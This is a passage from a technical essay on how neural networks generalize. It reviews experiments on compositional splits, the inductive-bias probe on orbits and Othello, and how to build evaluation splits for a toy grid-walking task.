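In a harder task, several objects fell and collided. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible sets of four. Kang and colleagues kept ten sets for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. People then judged how many generated videos looked physically wrong:

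| Sets in training | Training videos | Wrong on training sets | Wrong on new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These six sets included every pair of object types, and no smaller number could. The 67% therefore shows that seeing every pair was not enough. Kang and colleagues recommend increasing the variety of combinations rather than just the volume of data. But each set in this experiment came with 100,000 videos, so adding sets increased both. The steady results on training sets suggest that volume was not the main problem, but they don't isolate the effect of variety.

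In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models to draw simple shapes from explicit instructions, such as a radius in pixels or a colour. With the total number of images fixed, models that saw more combinations of colour and shape did better on unseen ones, although they saw fewer images per combination. More images per combination gave no consistent gain. With about 15,000 images in every run, accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared with six or more.

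They also compared unseen pairings with values outside the training range in the same models. These are the results when training included 75% of the combinations of position and size:

| Requested drawing | Position correct | Size correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar values, new pairing | 100% | 99.7% |
| Size out of range | 100% | 21.8% |
| Position out of range | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Both out of range | 1.1% | 2.8% |

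Labeling all four rows "out-of-distribution" would hide the difference between near-perfect accuracy and near-total failure. The third row also shows interference, because an unfamiliar position caused errors in size even though the requested size was familiar.

Pairing shape with number of objects was harder. Models often drew touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one, and accuracy on shape was only 10% even when training included 75% of the combinations.

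When a model had only one feature to control, its out-of-range results depended on details that have little to do with whether it had learned a rule. Encoding the radius linearly instead of with sine waves raised accuracy on out-of-range sizes from 7.1% to 51.5%. Of ten rotation runs that differed only in their random seed, four had an average error below 2 degrees on unseen angles and three had errors above 30 degrees, so a single run could have suggested either success or failure.

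### Withholding the task

A network can predict new cases of its training task very accurately and still be of little use for other questions about the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore withheld tasks instead of cases. Their inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network on a little data from a new task and examines how the network extrapolates. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read activations.

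Suppose the world is a line of five positions. The network starts at position 1 and reads a list of moves, each of which is left, right or stay. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. After pretraining the network to predict legal next moves, the experimenter does the following:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each position at random.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each with the number assigned to its final position.
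3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Use it to label new sequences.
5. Repeat with new random assignments, a hundred in all, starting from the pretrained network each time.

The experimenter then compares the labels for pairs of new sequences. If m_D(x) is the label for sequence x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) is the position where x ends, the two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] when φ(x) = φ(x′),

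D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

R-IB measures whether the network respects states, meaning that it gives the same label to two routes that lead to the same position. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. As with compression and distinction in the taxi tests, neither score is enough alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For a state with no labelled example, the method requires only that all sequences leading to it get the same label, whatever that label is.

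### Accurate orbits and strange forces

Vafa and colleagues applied the idea to planets by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which only the star's gravity acts on each planet. The network received lists of coordinates and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, it explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

That R² is less impressive than it sounds because planets move little between observations. Based on the published errors, a program that repeats the last position would have an R² of about 0.998 relative to each orbit's average position. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that program's, and the network remained accurate when it generated 100 steps in a row.

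For the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The new tasks were random linear functions of the state, again with 100 examples each. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

A second test used force. Newton's law says that the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The experimenters fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to summarize its predictions on others. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One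 was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't mention distance. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so this formula gives practically the same force for every planet.

Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But since all five samples were random sets of 1,000 predictions by the same fine-tuned network, a simpler explanation is that the predictions follow no short formula, so the search finds a different poor formula each time. Under either explanation, the network had not used Newton's law to generalize.

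A control program received the true states and made predictions by averaging the two nearest labelled examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the labelled data were sufficient. But the program was interpolating and had no formula for gravity. Passing this test would therefore be evidence that a network uses the right state, but not that it has learned the law.

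### The line and Othello

On the line with five positions, every pretrained network's top prediction was a legal move, and in Othello at least 99% of top predictions were legal. The probe scores were much lower. The last column of this table gives accuracy on a more natural new task, predicting whether Black or White has more discs.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB | Majority of discs |
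|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 78.6% |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90.1% |
| Simple recurrent, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| Simple recurrent, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |

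The line gives the clearest result. With 100 examples and five positions, nearly every position has labelled examples, so a learner that tracked its position could answer almost everything. The transformer fell well short of this, and the LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) came closer.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret because pretraining greatly improved the transformer's accuracy on the majority task but did not improve its R-IB and lowered its D-IB. D-IB may be the wrong measure here. The test boards all came from the first ten moves of closely related games, so many differ by only a few discs. A network that represents each square separately will tend to give such boards similar labels, which is sensible for most questions about a board but lowers D-IB when the labels are random. All five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tested had a lower D-IB in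 Othello after pretraining.

They also report that models with better probe scores transfer better to three new tasks about the board, citing unsigned correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten models, using the summary ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), the correlations with accuracy are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Models with better ratios tended to transfer worse, largely because the untrained simple recurrent network had by far the highest ratio and did poorly on all three tasks. The Othello data therefore do not support the claim.

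More persuasively, the networks confused different boards more often when the boards allowed the same legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. This suggests that pretraining on legal moves makes a network more likely to keep the information needed to choose legal moves, though boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common.

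This doesn't contradict the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which tested how the network chooses moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the same representation when it learns something new from a few examples.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result might mean that the network never represented the state or that fine-tuning damaged the representation. To find out which, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They left one copy of the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict force from its activations. On 50 test sets with parameters outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned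 copy. Fine-tuning had greatly altered the deeper layers and made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from them.

They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That applies to the experiment on our solar system, where all the planets orbit the Sun. The larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues sampled stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and still did not produce Newton's law, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation.

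The linear probe is also less conclusive than its correlation suggests. Its average error was 24.5%, and the formula fitted to its predictions contained 1/r² plus a leftover term, not the product of the masses divided by r². The main comparison included a linear probe on the raw coordinates, which reached 0.45, but no untrained transformer, the control used in the original Othello experiment. The network also may not use the force that the probe reads. *The Objective Decides* (2026) distinguishes between what a probe can read and what the model uses for conserved quantities such as angular momentum, and reports that whether a model uses one depends on its training objective.

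Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model seem to have already learned something it hadn't. On simulated supernovae, Internò and colleagues' models predicted the dynamics badly, and a linear probe recovered the energy poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network the new task from scratch.

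A model's failure on a task may be weak evidence about what it knows. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without saying that those 10 values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three models had certainly seen Newton's law in training, so they failed because they didn't recognize when to apply it.

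### Predicting an orbit without force

An ellipse is enough to predict an orbit, and Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity. The simulated planets did not attract each other, so their orbits were exact ellipses, and nothing in the training data favoured a network that calculated forces over one that fitted curves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training setup to see which of the two methods a transformer would learn. They first found a problem with the original experiment's input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, the best linear reading of the tokens' positions had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. With positions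 this inaccurate, a network can't accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate force.

Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly as the network generated an orbit, sometimes sending the planet into the sun. They added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to recover from such errors. With both changes, their networks predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

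The remaining choice was how many past positions the network could use. They measured how accurately linear probes could read force and the shape of the ellipse from the activations:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network tended to use force when its memory was short and the ellipse, Kepler's method, when its memory was long. The long-memory network also made better predictions, so choosing between the networks on accuracy alone would have meant choosing the one that used Kepler's method.

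The result for two positions is less of a discovery than it seems. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. Any network that receives only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to calculate something close to the last term, so the experimenters' restriction supplied much of the answer. They also used the same gravitational strength in every orbit, which means that the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

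Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they used linear probes to test for force and did not test the network in new situations. Giving the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit would be one such test. The positions before the push would lie on a different ellipse from those after it, so a network that fits one curve to the whole history should make wrong predictions, while a network that uses only the last two positions should recover within a couple of steps.

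## Building a split for a new toy task, step by step

Several disputes over the earlier experiments depended on facts that the experimenters could have calculated before training, such as whether averaging fills a gap or whether the data determine the missing answers. A task small enough to count by hand shows how to calculate such facts. A walker stands on a grid of six columns and six rows with wrap-around edges, so a step east from the last column leads to the first. It always starts in the same cell and takes ten steps, each north, south, east or west. A network reads the ten moves and has to name the final cell, which is labelled with an arbitrary token. The figures for the walker come from counting sequences, not from trained networks.

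The procedure has eight steps:

1. List the rival predictors.
2. Group the sequences by what each rival sees, and withhold whole groups.
3. Check that every move still appears in every position in training.
4. Calculate whether the training data determine the withheld answers.
5. Run the rivals on the split, and change the split if one of them does well.
6. Train with several seeds on several holdouts.
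7. Train on a random split of the same size as a control.
8. Choose checkpoints without looking at the withheld cases.

### Why a random split is too easy

There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 move sequences. The order of the moves doesn't matter on this grid, so the final cell depends only on how many moves go in each direction. Ten moves allow only 286 different sets of counts. Each step also switches the sum of the walker's column and row numbers between even and odd, so after ten steps the walker can be in only 18 of the 36 cells.

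A table with one entry for each set of counts would solve the task without tracking the walker. If training used a random 1% of the sequences, or about 10,500, this table would answer 99.8% of the rest correctly. If training used 80%, the table would lack an entry for only about one of the 210,000 test sequences.

Networks may well do something similar. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained shallow transformers on 19 tasks in which each input changes a hidden state. For every task, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences of 100 inputs. One task was to say whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. When they changed the share of 1s in the test sequences, the transformer's accuracy fell, and it did worst on numbers of 1s that were rare in training. A recurrent network made no such errors. The researchers suggest that the transformer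 counted the 1s and then used a memorized answer for each count.

### From counts to net movement

Here are five rivals for the walker:

- The most common cell: always name the cell where most training sequences end.
- The nearest sequence: copy the answer of the training sequence that differs in the fewest moves.
- The count table.
- The net-movement table: cancel opposite moves, then look up what is left, such as "4 east".
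- Averaging: use the net-movement table, but if an entry is missing, average the row and column numbers stored for the four nearest net movements.

The nearest-sequence program fails even on a random split, because changing a single move always changes the final cell. The count table fails if the experimenter withholds whole sets of counts, but the net-movement table can still work because different sets can have the same net movement, as "four east, three north, three south" and "five east, one west, two north, two south" do. If the experimenter withheld a random fifth of the 286 sets, the net-movement table would still get about 98% right on average.

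The groups should therefore be the 121 possible net movements. Withholding a net movement also withholds every set of counts and every sequence that produces it. An experimenter who can't list the equivalent sequences by inspection can estimate the classes from outputs, as Pruthi and colleagues did for string functions.

Going one step further and grouping the sequences by final cell would be a mistake. If a whole cell were withheld, the network would never learn to produce that cell's token, so its failure there wouldn't show whether it had learned the grid.

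In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues describe a split as a rule that sorts examples by some property of the data. Here, that property is net movement. Only 11% of the 619 language experiments they reviewed used fully generated data, which they say often gives the most precise measurements. They also found that a growing share of experiments claimed to test generalization without checking how the test data differed from the training data.

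For a first draft of the split, number the columns 0 to 5 from west to east and the rows 0 to 5 from south to north, start the walker at column 0, row 0, and withhold four net movements:

| Net movement | Sequences withheld | Final cell | Training sequences that still end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 west, 1 north | 25,200 | column 3, row 1 | 29,660 |
| 1 west, 3 north | 25,200 | column 5, row 3 | 29,660 |
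| 4 east | 14,400 | column 4, row 0 | 47,021 |
| 4 south | 14,400 | column 0, row 2 | 47,021 |

The test set has 79,200 sequences, or 7.6% of the total. The last column matters because if a cell is rarely the answer in training, the network may learn not to predict it. Withholding "1 east, 1 north" would have been worse, since it accounts for more than four-fifths of the sequences that end in its cell.

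### Checking coverage and identifiability

In the remaining training data, each of the four moves makes up 24.8% to 25.2% of the moves at every position. Pruthi and colleagues' measure of coverage shift by position is below 0.01, so unfamiliar moves or positions could not explain a failure.

The experimenter then has to check that the answers are identifiable. Take a withheld sequence that starts with five moves east and continues west, north, south, north, south, for a net movement of 4 east. Its answer follows from three training sequences:

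1. Look up "five east, then five north". The walker ends at column 5, row 5.
2. Look up "three west, two east, then five north". The walker ends in the same cell, so the two openings must also have led to a single cell.
3. Look up "three west, two east", followed by the original ending of west, north, south, north, south. The walker ends at column 4, row 0, which is the answer to the withheld sequence.

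This calculation assumes that a move from a given cell always has the same effect, and that the same move never takes walkers in different cells to the same cell. It doesn't require knowing that the cells form a grid. It works for all 79,200 withheld sequences, because every five-move opening has a substitute with a different net movement that leads to the same cell, and the three sequences the calculation needs can always come from the training data.

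That result assumes training on every sequence outside the holdout. A smaller sample may lack some of the necessary sequences, so the experimenter has to repeat the check on the actual training data, for example with a solver like the one Gray used.

Grouping by net movement also leaves the training set unchanged under any reordering of the moves. A symmetry of this kind caused the kernel method to score zero on doubles in modular addition. Removing a few hundred random sequences from the training set is an easy precaution that breaks the symmetry.

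### Running the rivals

Before training any network, the experimenter tests the rival predictors. This table gives their accuracy in percent. A lookup table with no entry for a sequence predicts the most common cell, which is the starting cell.

| Predictor | Random split | First draft | Revised split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common cell | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest sequence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count table | 100 | 0 | 0 |
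| Net-movement table | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging | 100 | 31.8 | 0 |
| Three-step calculation | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first draft is flawed because averaging gets every "3 west, 1 north" sequence right. The four nearest net movements end in columns 2 and 4 and rows 0 and 2, which average to column 3, row 1. Averaging fails on the other three groups because their final cells are on the edge of the numbered grid. For instance, the neighbours of column 5 are columns 4 and 0, which average to 2.

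The revised split replaces "3 west, 1 north" with "3 west, 1 south", which ends at column 3, row 5. The new group is the same size as the old one and leaves the same number of training sequences for its final cell. Averaging now scores zero, and the coverage and identifiability checks still pass.

A program that placed the columns and rows on circles, as networks do with numbers in modular addition, could still get the right answer by averaging. This would work for any choice of net movements, because the rule is linear in those coordinates. But such a program would already represent how the grid wraps around, which is a large part of what the experimenter wants to find.

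### How many runs?

A single training run can be misleading. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, but from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor").

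They also cite earlier results on synthetic tasks. In one, 50 runs all scored above 99% on ordinary test data but ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on a generalization set. In another, most of 5,000 recurrent networks failed to combine lookup tables, but a few succeeded.

An average hides this kind of variation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied transformers that had to add longer numbers than those in training, and found that runs fell into a successful group and a failing one. It therefore reports the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average of those runs separately. For the walker, it would be best to report the accuracy of every run. If only one run in five learned the grid on average, there would be a 33% chance that five runs all failed, and about a 1% chance that 20 runs did.

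Depth and weight decay can also affect which rule a model learns, and fifty runs with one set of hyperparameters would not show this. In the experiment with 270 bracket classifiers, Li and colleagues found that one-layer transformers never followed the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could follow either nesting or counting. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting.

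Hupkes and colleagues distinguish testing a particular trained model from testing a training procedure. One run of the walker experiment can show that a particular network handles the withheld movements. A claim that transformers learn the grid from such data is about the procedure, so it needs many runs.

### How many holdouts?

The same applies to the choice of groups. "4 east" might be easy for reasons that don't apply to "1 west, 3 north", so the experimenter should draw several sets of net movements, check each set and report accuracy for every movement.

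*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) recommends using several biased splits when no new test data is available. For seven language tasks, it compares performance on different splits with performance on new samples from similar sources, such as news from a later year. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks. In detecting swapped words, for example, BERT made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split but only 45% fewer on new text. Testing on longer sentences still overestimated performance on five tasks, and splits designed to make training and test data very different did so on four.

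The finding about random splits does not apply directly to the walker. New text differs from old text in ways nobody controls, but new sequences from the walker's generator follow the same distribution as the old ones, so a random split estimates accuracy on them well. However, it doesn't show whether the model learned a grid or a count table. The advice to use several biased splits still applies, because each one rules out different rival explanations or tests different cases.

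Results also depend on how many similar cases the experimenter withholds along with each test case. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022), withholding every structure similar to the tested one lowered accuracy by 74.9 and 45.8 points on two datasets, compared with ordinary splits by sentence template. For the walker, one holdout could remove isolated net movements and another could remove a cluster of neighbouring ones.

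Training a network for every holdout can take a lot of compute. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less, for pictures with labelled features such as shape, size and colour. It removes combinations of all the features in a single split, rather than training a separate network for each pair of features. A setting determines how many feature values a test picture may share with the closest training picture. Accuracy mostly rose with this number, and no model generalized properly when the test used feature values absent from training.

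Over more than 5,000 training runs, accuracy was 11.6% lower on average with the single split than with separate pairs, but the types of network ranked in much the same order. The two accuracies are hard to compare directly because the single split removed about 40% of the data and the separate pairs only 10%. A single split is a reasonable way to rank many large networks. The walker needs only small ones, so separate holdouts are practical, and they show which movements cause trouble.

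One of the separate-pair results also shows that an average can hide large differences between runs. Five runs of one network averaged 10.79% on new combinations of shape and size, with a standard error of 10.79. Four runs at zero and one at about 54% would produce those numbers.

### A control of equal size

Low accuracy on the withheld movements could mean that the network needed more data or longer training. To check this, the experimenter trains the same network on a random split that also withholds 79,200 sequences. If it scores 100% on the random holdout and 40% on the structured one, the amount of data can't explain the gap.

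The revised split also makes four final cells rarer in training, which an ordinary random split does not. A stricter control withholds the same number of sequences ending in each of those cells, but picks them at random regardless of net movement. Each cell is then equally rare in both training sets, and the remaining difference is whether training includes the tested net movements.

### Choosing a checkpoint

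Accuracy on withheld cases can rise and fall during training, so picking the best checkpoint by its score on those cases inflates the result. When Camposampiero and colleagues instead picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on familiar combinations, its test accuracy was on average 9.3 points below the highest the network reached during training. When they validated on a withheld combination, the gap was 10.0 points.

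They conclude that familiar combinations are the better guide. But the difference is only 0.7 points, and they used only one withheld combination for validation. On the walker task, accuracy on familiar movements would probably reach 100% too early to help choose a checkpoint, as it did with COGS. It is safest to fix the length of training in advance and report the final checkpoint. If that isn't practical, the experimenter can reserve a few other net movements for validation and leave them out of the final test.

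### Adding a wall

So far, a network could pass by counting moves, since their order never matters. Adding a wall between column 5 and column 0 makes order matter, because a step into the wall leaves the walker in place. From the start, "east, west" ends in column 0, but "west, east" ends in column 1. The walker can now reach all 36 cells.

A count table can at best give the most common final cell for each set of counts, which is right for 64.5% of sequences. A program that models the grid but leaves out the wall is right for about a third. So if a network scores 95% on a random split, we can already rule out both methods as explanations for its score.

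But a random split doesn't rule out a larger table. The wall never blocks a step north or south, so it doesn't matter when those steps occur relative to the east and west moves. A table could store the east and west moves in order, together with the number of moves north and south. It would need 4,083 entries instead of 286 and would score about 99.9% on a random 80/20 split.

The new groups are the ordered strings of east and west moves. If the experimenter withholds "west, east, east", the test includes every sequence that has those three moves in that order, along with any arrangement of seven north and south moves. Withholding a string only when it appears with particular numbers of north and south moves would not be enough, because a program could look up the column and the row separately.

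A better shortcut uses two numbers: the walker's net movement east, and the farthest west of the start it would have gone without the wall. For "west, east, east" both are 1, and their sum is the correct column, 2. This works as long as the walker never hits the wall from the other side. A table of these pairs needs few entries, so blocking this shortcut requires withholding from training every string that gives a chosen pair.

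Training has to include plenty of sequences in which order matters. Withholding every sequence that the count table gets wrong would make the test unfair, because the count table would then fit the training data perfectly, as counting did in the bracket experiment.

The wall also invalidates the earlier identifiability check. A step west moves a walker from column 1 to column 0 but leaves a walker already in column 0 in place, so two openings can end in different cells and still lead to the same cell later. The experimenter can instead have a solver search for a table of single steps that fits every training sequence but gives a different answer on a withheld one. If no such table exists, the answer is identifiable.

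Even with the wall, a network doesn't have to compute the walker's position one move at a time. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can track a walker on a line with a wall at each end by detecting the walker's most recent contact with a wall. Some attention heads in their trained models picked out these contacts. A network using this method could predict every final cell correctly, so testing whether it also represents the intermediate cells would require a probe for the walker's position after each move.
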